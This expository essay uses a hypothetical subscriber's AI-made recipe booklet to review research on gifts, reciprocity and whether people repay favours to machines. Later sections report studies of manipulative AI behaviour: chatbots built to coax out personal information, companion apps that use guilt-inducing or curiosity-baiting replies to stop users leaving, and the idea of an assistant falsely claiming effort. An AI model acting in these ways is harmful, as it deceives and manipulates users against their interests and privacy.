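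The most important difference between the postcards and the tote bags is probably that the postcards came first, with no conditions. A tote bag that you get for donating is part of a trade, so neither side owes anything afterward. Someone who keeps four postcards and sends no money has received something for nothing. Ines is in the same position with her booklet. If the assistant had offered to show her the recipes once she renewed, it would have been selling them. The experiments also differ in that the Zurich donors were answering a real letter with their own money, while Fang and Bian's participants were dividing a prize they would probably never win.

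### Owing, being grateful and liking

A gift can make people comply without making them feel that they owe anything. Suppose a colleague you find dull drives you to the airport. You might feel indebted and buy him lunch as soon as possible so you can stop thinking about it. You might feel grateful and want something good to happen to him, whether or not it makes you even. Or you might enjoy his company more than you expected and help him next month because you like him. PsyPost's *Individuals prompted to experience gratitude and indebtedness* reports a similar distinction from recent research, in which gratitude makes people seek closeness and indebtedness makes them seek fairness.

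These feelings have different consequences for a company selling subscriptions. If Ines feels indebted, she can repay the debt by renewing once, perhaps with some resentment, and then cancel a month later without feeling guilty. She may stay for years if she feels grateful or has come to like the assistant.

Regan's raffle-ticket experiment can't separate these feelings, because all three would make people buy more tickets. Goei (2003) argues in *The Path from Favors to Compliance* that most explanations of such results assume the reciprocity norm makes people feel obliged, although the studies often confound obligation with other reasons for returning a favour. Goei set out to compare obligation and gratitude. The usual method is to do people a favour, ask how they feel about it and then make a request. Researchers check which feeling the favour increased, and whether people who felt it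 more strongly were more likely to comply. A feeling that passes both tests is called a *mediator*.

In *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*, Goei, Lindsey, Boster and colleagues (2003) tested liking and obligation as independent mediators in a study of 73 female undergraduates. With so few participants, it is hard to tell apart two feelings that tend to rise together. "Obligation" is also ambiguous, since one person may mean that it would be wrong not to repay a favour, and another that people would think badly of her if she didn't. Researchers can ask about the two separately, but people may be reluctant to admit to the second.

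In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt asked their decision makers about several feelings. Among those who said that the gifts had influenced them, two-thirds strongly agreed that they liked a seller who gave them a token better than the other seller, and about half strongly agreed that the giver deserved the sale. Despite the paper's title, only a fifth strongly agreed that they had felt obliged to buy. These percentages come from only about 15 people, who were explaining their behaviour after the fact.

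Workplace research also favours gratitude over obligation as an explanation. *Perceived organisational support* is an employee's sense that their employer values them and cares about their wellbeing. In three field studies, *Does felt obligation or gratitude better explain the relationship* found that gratitude explained better than felt obligation why employees with more of this support were more committed and did more to help the organisation beyond their duties. Years of support from an employer are more like a year of help from an assistant than a can of Coke is.

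Most of these experiments measure compliance, so they can't show whether gifts also change what people believe. Of the studies Malmendier and Schmidt mention, the closest to a test of attitudes looked at a large anti-poverty programme in Uruguay. Households that benefited were 21 to 28 percentage points more likely to favour the government than those that did not. Gratitude may explain this, but the programme was also good evidence of what the government would do for them, and they may have wanted it to continue.

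### When a favour is worth returning

Economists have tried to express reciprocity mathematically. In a model that Matthew Rabin published in 1993, people want to help those who they believe mean well towards them, and to hurt those who they believe mean badly. Armin Falk, who ran the postcard experiment, and Urs Fischbacher later developed a theory in which the kindness of an act depends on both its outcome and the intention behind it. A much simplified version of these models says that a person tries to maximise

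own payoff + r × k × (giver's payoff),

where r is how ready she is to reciprocate and k is how kind she thinks the giver has been. If returning the favour costs her c and benefits the giver by b, the first part falls by c and the second rises by r × k × b. She should therefore return it when

r × k × b > c.

k can be negative, in which case she would accept a loss to make the giver worse off. This may explain why decision makers avoided sellers who had kept the token.

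The recipe booklet example could work as follows, using invented numbers. Another month of the assistant costs $20, and Ines thinks it is worth $17 to her, so renewing would leave her $3 worse off (c = 3). The company would make $12 from her renewal (b = 12). Her readiness to reciprocate, r, is 0.4. Before the booklet, she thinks the company is mildly kind (k = 0.3). Then r × k × b = 0.4 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.44, which is less than c, so she cancels.

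Suppose the booklet raises k to 0.8. The left-hand side becomes 3.84, and she renews. If the renewal request makes her suspect that the booklet was meant to get her to renew, k might fall to 0.5. The left-hand side is then 2.40, and she cancels. With these numbers, k has to stay above 0.625 for her to renew. This assumes that Ines can see kindness in something a computer did and will credit it to the company she pays.

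The formula helps explain why gifts mostly work on people who are already close to agreeing. If the assistant were worth only $10 to Ines, c would be 10, and even the kindest possible company (k = 1) would reach only 4.80, which is too little. Similarly, Malmendier and Schmidt's decision makers refused to buy a much worse product for themselves. When the client was paying, c was zero, so any positive k was enough. But the formula then leaves out concern for the client, which we might expect a decent person to have.

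It is less clear that k should stand for kindness. The decision makers in Munich returned favours from sellers who they believed were trying to manipulate them, which is hard to explain with a model based on good intentions. Chao (2015) found that people reciprocate the intention to give them something, regardless of any ulterior motive or how useful the favour is. If so, k might hardly fall when Ines recognises the motive behind the booklet. Suspicion may still matter in some situations. In a dissertation at Arizona State University, White found that making people think about scarcity strengthened the effect of reciprocity appeals, apparently by making them more grateful. This effect depended on cues that someone was trying to persuade them.

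Malmendier and Schmidt propose a model based on surprise instead of kindness. In it, people care more about someone who has treated them better than they expected, and less about someone who has treated them worse. This would explain why a gift three times as large worked less well in another version of the game. Decision makers favoured the giver 50% of the time instead of 68%, perhaps because they expected sellers to make a gift that helped them so much. The larger gift worked better in Zurich, but there the gift was postcards from a charity, which few people expect. Falk also suspected that surprise was important, and that donors who got used to gifts might stop feeling that they had to repay them.

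If this is right, a second booklet would do less for the company than the first. By the third year Ines might expect one, and if it didn't come, she could be less likely to renew than if the assistant had never given her anything.

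## Does a gift work better when it fits the person?

Unlike the recipe booklet, Regan's Cokes, the Zurich postcards and the Munich tokens were the same for everyone who got them. Ines may be more willing to renew because the recipes are useful to her, because they look like a lot of work, or because they make her think the assistant knows her. Experiments with presents between people can partly separate these reasons. In one of the clearest, a present worked well even though most people would rather have had the money.

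### Seven euros folded into a shirt

Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011), in *The Currency of Reciprocity*, hired people to catalogue the libraries of two economics chairs at a German university. The job lasted three hours, paid €12 an hour and offered no prospect of further work. The workers sat in separate rooms and typed details of books into a database that recorded how many characters they entered. They did not know they were in an experiment. Before they started, most of them learned that they would also get a gift worth €7, about a fifth of their base pay, in one of five forms.

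| Gift | Workers | Output compared with no gift |
|---|---|---|
| €7 in cash | 34 | +5% |
| Wrapped thermos flask | 15 | +25% |
| The same flask with its price showing | 15 | +21% |
| Choice between the flask and €7 | 22 | +25% |
| €7 as origami | 18 | +29% |

The origami was a shirt folded from a five-euro note, stuck to a postcard along with a two-euro coin. The 5% gain from plain cash could easily be chance, since the group without a gift had only 35 workers. The other four gifts all did clearly better than both no gift and plain cash, with no detectable difference among the four.

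The flask added 19% to the wage bill and 25% to output, so it paid for itself if we ignore the time spent buying and wrapping it. Its effect lasted the full three hours, whereas the surprise raise in Gneezy and List's library job seemed to wear off after 90 minutes. Workers who got plain cash made fewer mistakes than those who got nothing, but worked at about the same speed.

Showing workers the flask's €7 price made little difference, so overestimating its price doesn't seem to explain why they worked harder. Most also didn't prefer the flask to the money, since 18 of the 22 workers who were given the choice took the money. They then worked as hard as the people who had received a flask. So workers put in more effort for the flask even though cash suited most of them better.

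Kube and colleagues take this as evidence against explaining their results with Prendergast and Stole's model, in which a present shows how well the giver understands the recipient's tastes. An employer who offers a choice more or less admits that he doesn't know what the worker would like. But the experiment can't rule out a benefit from fit, because nobody received a present chosen specifically for them. A keen hiker might have typed even faster if the flask had come from someone who knew about the hiking.

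Visible effort is the explanation that fits best. Seven euros can come out of a university budget without anyone thinking about the worker, but somebody has to buy a flask or fold a banknote. The researchers point to a model by Ellingsen and Johannesson, in which kind people mind spending time on others less than selfish people do. Time is then better evidence of kindness than money is, and workers may try harder for an employer they think is kind. This would also explain why letting workers choose worked so well, since the employer had already bought and wrapped the flask before the worker turned it down.

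Surprise could explain much of this too. An origami shirt made of money is a stranger gift than an extra €7, and Malmendier and Schmidt's model predicts that people repay treatment that exceeds their expectations. The researchers found no sign that the origami left people in a better mood, but they only asked at the end of the three hours. They also accept that testing the kindness explanation directly would require evidence about what the workers thought of their employer.

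### Compliments and a second chocolate

A compliment takes even less effort than origami. Kirchler and Palan (2017), in *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, sent three young men to buy plain vanilla cones from the same McDonald's salesperson, five minutes apart. One just ordered. Another added, "You have the best ice cream in town." The third gave a tip, which averaged 13% of the price. They swapped roles between restaurants and weighed each cone outside. Across 36 salespeople, the average cone weighed 106 grams with no gift, 117 grams after a compliment and 127 grams after a tip. Per euro spent, though, the customers got more ice cream with a compliment (146 grams) than with a tip (140 grams).

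The researchers then tried the same thing with durum doner, a kebab in a wrap, at 54 restaurants and snack bars in Austria and Munich. This time each customer went back to the same seller on five consecutive days, and the one who complimented the seller varied the wording. On the first day, the compliment added only about 3 grams to a wrap that typically weighed a little over 400. On the fifth, it added about 23. The tip added about 17 grams on both the first and last days.

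The gap between the complimented and ordinary wraps didn't grow steadily from the first day to the fifth. On the three days in between, it was about 12, 12 and 3 grams. Many sellers also changed during the week, so the fifth day's averages come from around 40 wraps of each kind, compared with 69 on the first. Still, when Kirchler and Palan compared each seller's wraps over time, those of the complimented customers grew by nearly 5 grams a visit, and the difference from the trend for tips was too large to put down to chance. This is some evidence that small gestures don't always lose their effect within a week, so a second booklet looks more promising for the company than it would under the surprise model.

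The McDonald's staff were giving away their employer's ice cream, and the Munich decision makers were spending their client's money. But many of the kebab sellers owned their shops and paid for the meat themselves. These owners responded to compliments and tips much as employees did, with only weak evidence that compliments worked less well on them. This matters for Ines because she would be renewing with her own money.

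None of the compliments was tailored to a particular seller. Any kebab seller would be pleased to hear that his doner was the best in town, so this was flattery. The sellers may have wanted to return a kindness, or they may have thought a customer who loved the food would appreciate more of it.

*Sweetening the Till* (Strohmetz, Rind and colleagues, 2002) reports restaurant experiments in which the gift looked more personal than it was. In the second experiment, described in Now I Know's *How to Mint Extra Tips?*, one experienced waitress served 80 parties and followed a randomly chosen instruction when she brought each bill. She offered no chocolate, one piece each, two pieces each, or one piece each and then, after starting to leave, a second piece for everyone.

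Tips were 18.95% of the bill with no chocolate, 19.59% with one piece, and 21.62% with two, according to *Give Them Candy*. That makes the tip 3% larger with one piece and 14% larger with two than with no chocolate. When the second piece seemed to be an afterthought, the tip was 21% larger, which would be about 23% of the bill.

The last two groups got the same amount of chocolate, so the difference in tips must come from how the waitress offered it. The researchers thought she had seemed to be making a personal gesture, and they argue that reciprocity explains their results better than good mood does. But she was following a script, and nothing she knew about the diners led her to turn back. A scripted gesture can therefore work as well as a spontaneous one if people can't tell the difference. However, the afterthought raised tips by only about 1.4% of the bill compared with offering two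 chocolates at once, and each group had roughly 20 tables. The waitress also knew which instruction she was following, and may have been a little warmer when she came back.

Personal touches can also reduce tips. Popular Science's *Why People Love Tipping Waiters* reports on a later study in which diners tipped less when staff drew a smiley face or wrote "thank you" on the bill, although earlier work found that thanking people this way increased tips. The researchers estimated that a server with $2,000 of bills in a week could lose $42 this way, at least when the service was better than expected. Perhaps a smiley face makes good service look like an attempt to get a tip.

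### What recipients want

Most research on whether gifts fit their recipients measures how much people appreciate, enjoy or value the gifts. It rarely measures what people do in return, so it can show that Ines would love her booklet without showing that she would renew.

People appreciate gifts they asked for more than "thoughtful" ones they didn't, according to Smith School of Business' *Why You Shouldnt Put a Price on a Great Gift*. Givers, however, tend to aim for a big reaction. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Pick Gifts That Will “Wow” Rather Than Satisfy Recipients* describes research by Yang and Urminsky, who found that people especially enjoy receiving things like books and money, which givers often avoid because they don't produce a big visible reaction. *Asymmetries in Gift-Exchange* (Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 196 young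 Mexicans imagined either buying a present for someone special or receiving one. Those who imagined buying cared more about the present being surprising, original and useful than those who imagined receiving.

*The Downside of Generosity* (Jang, Chaudhry and Fishbach, 2026) cites work by Ward and Broniarczyk showing that people often choose presents that highlight how well they know the recipient, even when the recipient would prefer something else. If an assistant wrote Ines a poem about her grandmother's kitchen, mentioning the caraway, the plum cake and the soup, the poem might show as much knowledge of her as the booklet does but please her less. The booklet comes closer to meeting a request, because she had complained that nobody ever wrote down the plum cake recipe.

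Spending more does not reliably make up for a poor fit. Jang and colleagues cite Flynn and Adams for the point that price only partly determines how much a present is worth to a recipient, and Waldfogel for estimates that recipients would often pay at least a third less for their presents than the givers did. A poorly chosen present can also do harm. *Women Are Better at Selecting Gifts than Men* mentions an experiment with romantic partners in which bad gifts harmed the relationship. Similarly, an assistant that confidently gave Ines recipes from the wrong grandmother might do worse than one that gave her no recipes.

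The giver's thoughtfulness also seems to earn less appreciation than people expect. The newsletter *Links I Would Gchat You If We Were Friends* quotes advice from a 2012 study, almost certainly Zhang and Epley's, that anyone who wants to be appreciated should find a good present and "ignore whether it is a thoughtful gift or not". Putting thought into a present mostly makes the giver feel closer to the recipient. If so, Ines's appreciation should depend mainly on whether the recipes are good, and it may matter little that no person thought about her while producing them.

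This is hard to reconcile with the origami result, where the amount of money was the same and only the effort differed. One possible explanation is that appreciation and repayment depend on different things. Ines could be equally grateful for two presents but feel more inclined to repay the one that took more effort. The effort was also visible in the origami, whereas a friend can spend an afternoon thinking about what to buy without the recipient knowing.

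### A present that everybody gets

Jang and colleagues measured what people gave back. In one of their experiments, 120 people answered a question about their favourite film and then each received two virtual flowers, supposedly from two people who had read the answers. One sender had given a flower only to them, and the other had given flowers to all three people in the group. When asked which sender they would like to send a flower to, 75% chose the one who had given only to them, although participants rated the one who had given to everyone as much more generous.

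A similar experiment with 404 people comes closer to testing whether it matters that a gift responds to something about the recipient. Half the participants believed that the sender had read their answer before deciding whether to give them a flower, and half believed that the computer had decided by tossing a coin. Although the flower was only an icon, people valued it about one point more, on a scale from 0 to 6, when they thought the sender had read their answer. They also felt closer to the sender when they were the only recipient, but only if they thought the sender had chosen them deliberately. The experiment didn't measure whether people returned the favor.

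A company that makes booklets for millions of subscribers gives about as widely as anyone can, and making every booklet different may not be enough to avoid the problem. In another of the experiments, people felt no closer to a sender who gave five people five different flowers than to one who gave them five identical ones. But those participants had no reason to think that their particular flower suited them, whereas Ines has nine reasons to think her booklet suits her. She may also never learn that her neighbour got one too.

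Giving widely has some advantages for a company. Jang and colleagues asked 254 Americans to choose between two sportswear brands, one that donated to a single state and one that donated the same amount to that state and to three others. Only 5% preferred the single-state brand when the state both brands gave to was not their own, compared with 33% when it was. People were therefore more likely to choose the single-state brand when it seemed more attached to them, but two-thirds of those whose state benefited still chose the more generous brand.

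### What an easy gift reveals

Economists call an action a *signal* when it reveals something about a person that others can't observe directly. A present signals that the giver cares only if an uncaring giver wouldn't bother with it. Suppose half the people Ines knows care about her and would spend up to eight hours making her a booklet, while the other half merely want something from her and would spend up to one. If a booklet takes five hours to make, only the people who care will make one, so she can infer that anyone who gives her one cares. If software can produce it in ten seconds, both groups will send one, and she can't tell from the booklet whether the giver cares.

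Real people are less predictable, but the same logic applies. Suppose that when a booklet takes five hours, 30% of the people who care make one and 1% of the others do. A booklet is then 30 times as likely to come from someone who cares. If Ines starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the giver cares, getting the booklet should raise her estimate to about 97%. When a booklet takes ten seconds, perhaps 98% of the people who care send one, and so do 90% of the others. Getting one should then raise her estimate only from 50% to about 52%.

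When a gift is easy to make, giving nothing is also stronger evidence that someone doesn't care. With the five-hour booklet, there is a 41% chance that a person who didn't make one cares about her, because most people who care have other things to do. With the ten-second booklet, the chance falls to 17%. If everyone has an assistant that can write a decent birthday message, people will get little credit for sending one and will look worse if they forget.

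A friend who made the booklet would also have had to listen. People forget most of what they hear, so a friend who still remembers the caraway months later was probably paying attention when Ines mentioned it. Memory software stores the remark whether or not anyone is interested in her. The company may have spent a lot on that software, but it built it for all its customers, so the expense isn't evidence of how it regards Ines. If she reasoned this way, the booklet would leave her estimate of the company's kindness, k in the reciprocity formula, at 0.3, and with the earlier numbers she would cancel. A free month would fit her less well but might be a better signal of kindness, because the company would be giving up money she might otherwise have paid.

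The compliments and the second chocolate are hard to explain on this account. They took almost no effort or money, and an insincere person could offer them just as easily, yet people gave something in return. The recipients may have assumed they were sincere without thinking about it. Or they may simply have enjoyed being esteemed, which is how Kirchler and Palan expected compliments to work. In that case, a small gesture could succeed without being evidence of anything, if the recipient values the giver's good opinion. Friendly talk from software seems to be less welcome. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) concludes that relational talk by an AI backfires in commercial interactions, and its test materials include a chat about gift ideas with a website's AI marketing representative.

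### When the giver had help from an AI

Many people will soon receive a present that a chatbot helped to choose, if they haven't already. In *The Most Thoughtful Gift You Get This Holiday May Have Been Picked*, Gil (2026) reported in September that Adobe expected visits to American shopping sites from AI platforms to rise by 130% this holiday season. As this becomes common, even someone who chose a perfect present unaided may get less credit for it, because the recipient can't tell whether a chatbot helped.

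People seem less grateful for a gift when they know that an AI helped choose it. Ioku and Watamura (2026), in *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, studied 567 people and found that recipients expressed less gratitude when an AI had recommended the present than when a human had, whether the giver was a close friend or someone they barely knew. The signalling account can explain this only in part, because a giver who asks a colleague for ideas also outsources some of the thinking, though that conversation takes longer and the colleague has to think about the recipient. The study measured gratitude, so it can't show whether these recipients would have given less in return.

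In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), however, most participants thought that someone who used AI to help manage a relationship with them was making a real effort, while a few found it insincere. One woman nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI for similar advice themselves, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

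These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the AI added to a person's effort or replaced it. The mother could have carried on without asking the AI for advice, so asking was extra work on her daughter's behalf. Someone who lets a chatbot pick a present probably spends less time than they would choosing it themselves. The unsolicited thank-you emails that AI agents sent in December 2025 are an extreme case, because nobody put any effort into writing them.

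There is some evidence that people judge AI work by how long they think it took. In *Know Your Author* (2026), 78 readers of short stories labelled as AI-written estimated how long each had taken to create, and those who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.37). The same pattern appeared for stories labelled as human-written and for unlabelled ones. But readers may instead assume that a story took a long time because they enjoyed it. If people do reward apparent effort, a company could easily make its assistant say that it had spent all night on the booklet, and Ines would find that hard to check.

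People may miss love as well as effort when AI helps make something. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States, in which creators felt their AI-assisted work contained less of their love. This helped to explain why the work felt less authentic to them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in effort and quality. The experiments measured the feelings of creators, not recipients. But the paper also reviews earlier research in which buyers found handmade products more attractive than machine-made ones, and preferred human work most strongly when a product had symbolic value, as a dead grandmother's recipes do.

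If Ines's sister had used a chatbot to make the booklet, Ines might have been disappointed that her sister hadn't made it herself. She can't hold that against the assistant, because no one might otherwise have spent five hours on it. She would compare the booklet with having no recipes at all, which could make her more forgiving of how little work it took.

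## Do people return favours to machines?

Ines might love the booklet and still feel she owes nothing for it, because it came from software. When a friend does her a favour, she can picture the evening the friend spent on it and the friend's disappointment if she does nothing in return. She may doubt that a program gives anything up or minds how she responds. The best-known evidence that people return favours to machines anyway comes from a small experiment in the 1990s.

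### A computer that asked for help

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed. Half of the people got very useful results, and half got mediocre ones. In the second task, a computer asked for help building a colour palette that matched human vision, and people compared colours for as long as they liked.

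Half of each group did the second task on the computer they had just used, while the other half moved to an identical one. Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed did an average of 11.0 comparisons and those who moved did 5.9. Those who stayed worked at about the same pace but for longer, 104 seconds against 60. They also got more comparisons right, 4.47 against 3.19, but they attempted nearly twice as many.

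Moving people to another computer helped separate returning a favour from being in a good mood, as having the experimenter bring the Coke did in Regan's raffle-ticket study. Both groups had received equally good help, so a general good mood should have benefited either machine. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes and felt worse than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. Moving computers was therefore not just a nuisance that made people give up sooner.

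Each of the four groups had only about 19 people, and the paper doesn't report how much individuals varied. The extra help also came to just 44 seconds of work, a much smaller commitment than a year's subscription.

Fifteen years later, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) did not find a similar effect in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*. Their computer helped students decide which items would be most useful for surviving in a desert. One version offered relevant facts and told students they had scored 47 out of 50. The other offered useless facts and told them they had scored 13. The computer then asked them to rank sets of colours by brightness, supposedly to improve its colour perception. The 54 students in the analysis ranked about 11 sets on average, and those with the helpful computer did not rank detectably more.

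This is only weak evidence against the original result. Nobody switched computers, so the study left out Fogg and Nass's most important comparison. The number of sets each student ranked also varied so much that the helpful computer's lead would have had to be about six sets to be statistically significant, and the lead in 1997 was about five. The researchers excluded seven students who had ranked far more sets than the rest, which could have hidden an effect if most of those seven had used the helpful computer.

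Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that students who grew up with computers may not treat them the way people did in 1997. The more agreeable students did fewer favours for the helpful computer, although agreeable people tend to return favours to other people more readily. But today's assistants hold conversations and remember them, so results from a desktop program that searched a fake database may not show whether people would return favours to these assistants.

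### Taking advantage of a generous machine

In economic games, returning a favour costs money. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the Trust game in which the first player can either end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

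Among American second players, 75% chose the even split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. They were about as likely to have predicted that an AI would trust them (83%) as that a person would (79%). In two other games, where both players chose at the same time, people cooperated 13 percentage points less often with an AI than with a person.

People mostly took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more money, and a wish to beat machines doesn't seem to explain this. In a fourth game, players who betrayed a cooperative partner would have finished ahead of the partner but earned less than by cooperating. They cooperated with an AI 80% of the time and with a person 86% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which also found that people behave more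 selfishly towards them.

The reciprocity formula, r × k × b > c, suggests two reasons why someone might not return an AI's favour. Choosing the even split costs the second player 30 points (c) and gives the first player 70 (b). Suppose her readiness to reciprocate (r) is 0.6 and she rates a human partner's kindness (k) at 0.8. Then r × k × b is 33.6, more than the 30 it costs her, so she shares. If she thinks an AI's trust is only half as kind, because it followed a program and didn't have to overcome any temptation, the product falls to 16.8 and she doesn't share. She may also think that points are worth nothing to an AI, which would make b zero, so she wouldn't share however kind she thought the AI was.

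She would be right about the points, because nobody collected the AI's winnings. This makes it harder to explain why 34% shared with it. Some may have shared out of habit or because they like to think of themselves as fair, and others may have imagined a person who would benefit.

Ines's case is different because the company would make $12 if she renewed. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its winnings determined another person's pay. But Ines may see the kindness as coming from the assistant, while the money goes to the company. The formula works only if the party that was kind is also the one that gets the money. If she is fond of the assistant but indifferent to the company, she may feel no urge to renew. The company could encourage her to connect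 the two by putting its name on the booklet, though this would also make its motive easier to see.

The results of the Trust game and the colour task are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Fogg and Nass compared a computer that had helped with one that hadn't, and found that help mattered. Karpus and colleagues compared an AI with a person who had made the same generous move, and found that people repaid the person more often. People could well return some favours to machines, but fewer or smaller ones than they return to each other. What people gave up was also much more obvious in the game, where second players could see that sharing meant losing 30 points. People comparing colours probably didn't think about what another half-minute was worth.

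The tendency to exploit AI varies between countries. When Karpus and colleagues ran the Trust game in Japan, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person, a much smaller gap than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. The Japanese sample was too small to show that people in Japan treat AI and humans alike, but the difference between the countries was clear in this game. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more willing to believe that robots have feelings, or more likely to think of the humans behind them. They stress that the link between guilt and sharing is only a correlation.

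An AI can also lose people's cooperation by being too generous. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each earns more by betraying the other. They had a new partner each round and exchanged messages before choosing. People cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with other people. But they cooperated with agents instructed to be "fair" about as often as with other people. The fair agents weighed the common interest against their own, slightly favoured themselves and occasionally broke promises.

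This happened even though participants knew that the fair agents were machines and rated them as less able to feel than people. How much participants cooperated was most strongly related to what they thought other participants would do. Partners changed every round, so nobody was repaying a particular partner for an earlier favour. The fair agents therefore probably succeeded by making cooperation seem normal. If the same applies to assistants, Ines may see one that gives her presents and never seems to want anything as something to take from. However, agents that differed in fairness also wrote different messages, so the experiment can't show that the occasional broken promise itself helped.

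### Helping a machine that has done nothing for you

People sometimes help machines when there is nothing to repay. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then apologised. People offered it more emotional support, and were more willing to help it improve, when it had a human identity or expressed emotion. Greater empathy for the chatbot helped to explain this. Every version of the chatbot got the same number right, so a sense of debt can't account for the difference.

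Helping a machine can also make people feel better. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), some of the 295 participants did an AI agent a favour by answering its questions about messaging apps. They felt less lonely afterwards than those it hadn't asked for help. Fogg and Nass's participants were likewise happier when they worked for the computer that had helped them. The experiment doesn't show whether they worked longer because they were enjoying themselves or enjoyed themselves because they had repaid a favour.

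So instead of giving Ines presents, a company could have its assistant ask her for a favour, such as correcting its guess about how much butter goes in the plum cake. She might enjoy that and feel closer to the assistant without feeling that she owes it anything.

### Trading confidences

People also exchange information about themselves. If a new colleague tells you about her divorce, you may feel you should reveal something in return. Around 2000, Youngme Moon studied whether people would confide in a computer that had first told them something about itself.

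An experiment shows that a chatbot's reciprocal style can affect what people reveal. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with an ordinary chatbot or one of three kinds designed to collect personal details. One kind asked directly, another was meant to answer people's questions before asking its own, and the third used a warm, reciprocal style.

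People revealed more to the reciprocal chatbot than to the ordinary one. They revealed less to it than to either of the two blunter chatbots, but what they told it was more likely to be true. The researchers confirmed that 40 of the people who admitted to giving false details had done so. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. People also saw the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the blunter ones, and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. None of its users reported discomfort, while one person who had talked to the direct version felt "interrogated".

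The reciprocal style also included empathy, reassurance and a non-judgemental tone, and its questions followed more naturally from what people had just said. Any of these could have put people at ease, so the result doesn't prove that people repay confidences. The part that most resembled trading confidences was when the chatbot told short stories about other people's experiences. A few participants found these stories inauthentic or unnecessary coming from an AI.

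The chatbot that was meant to help before asking is closer to the booklet, since it did people a small favour and then made a request. It collected no more than the chatbot that asked directly. But more than half of the direct chatbots also answered people's questions before making the request, though they weren't instructed to. The two groups may therefore have received much the same favour, so the result may not be evidence against reciprocity.

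Disclosure also matters because whatever Ines reveals in a comfortable conversation can go into her user model, and from there into the next booklet. Even if a reciprocal style did not itself make her feel indebted, it could help an assistant learn enough about her to give her something she would want to repay.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, offer a more direct test of whether software can make people feel guilty. Their makers generally earn more when people keep talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. Five answered with some form of emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, and the sixth, a wellness app, never did.

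The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then sent a goodbye message. Jessie gave one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea to stay because it needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
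| Surprise that they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A role-played grab of the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The hint had the largest effect. The plea, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, had the smallest, although it seems the most likely to produce guilt.

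Afterwards, people rated how much guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment they had felt when they read the reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain why people stayed after any of the replies. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick protest and left.

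These ratings don't rule out every sense of obligation. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and classed 43% of the responses as polite. One person told Jessie "You have been more than enough" while trying to leave. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many seem to have followed the ordinary rule that you don't walk out on someone who is still talking, even though they didn't report feeling guilty. Ines could likewise thank the assistant for her booklet out of habit, without feeling she should pay for it.

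Jessie hadn't done anyone a favour either, so the experiment tested whether people felt bad about leaving, which isn't quite the same as feeling they owed something. It also lasted 15 minutes, compared with Ines's year. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but the researchers didn't compare the two durations for the plea. They accept that guilt might matter more in long or intimate relationships.

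The plea could also drive customers away. In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the hint. These people only imagined using the app, but the results suggest that an assistant would be unwise to remind Ines of everything it had done for her, and might do better to mention that it had found a tenth recipe.

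### Help as a track record

Past help might also make people do what an AI suggests for a simpler reason. If the AI has been right before, it will probably be right again. People who follow its advice for this reason aren't repaying a favour.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a helpful record in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, one per conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer,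 on a question the student had been unsure about.

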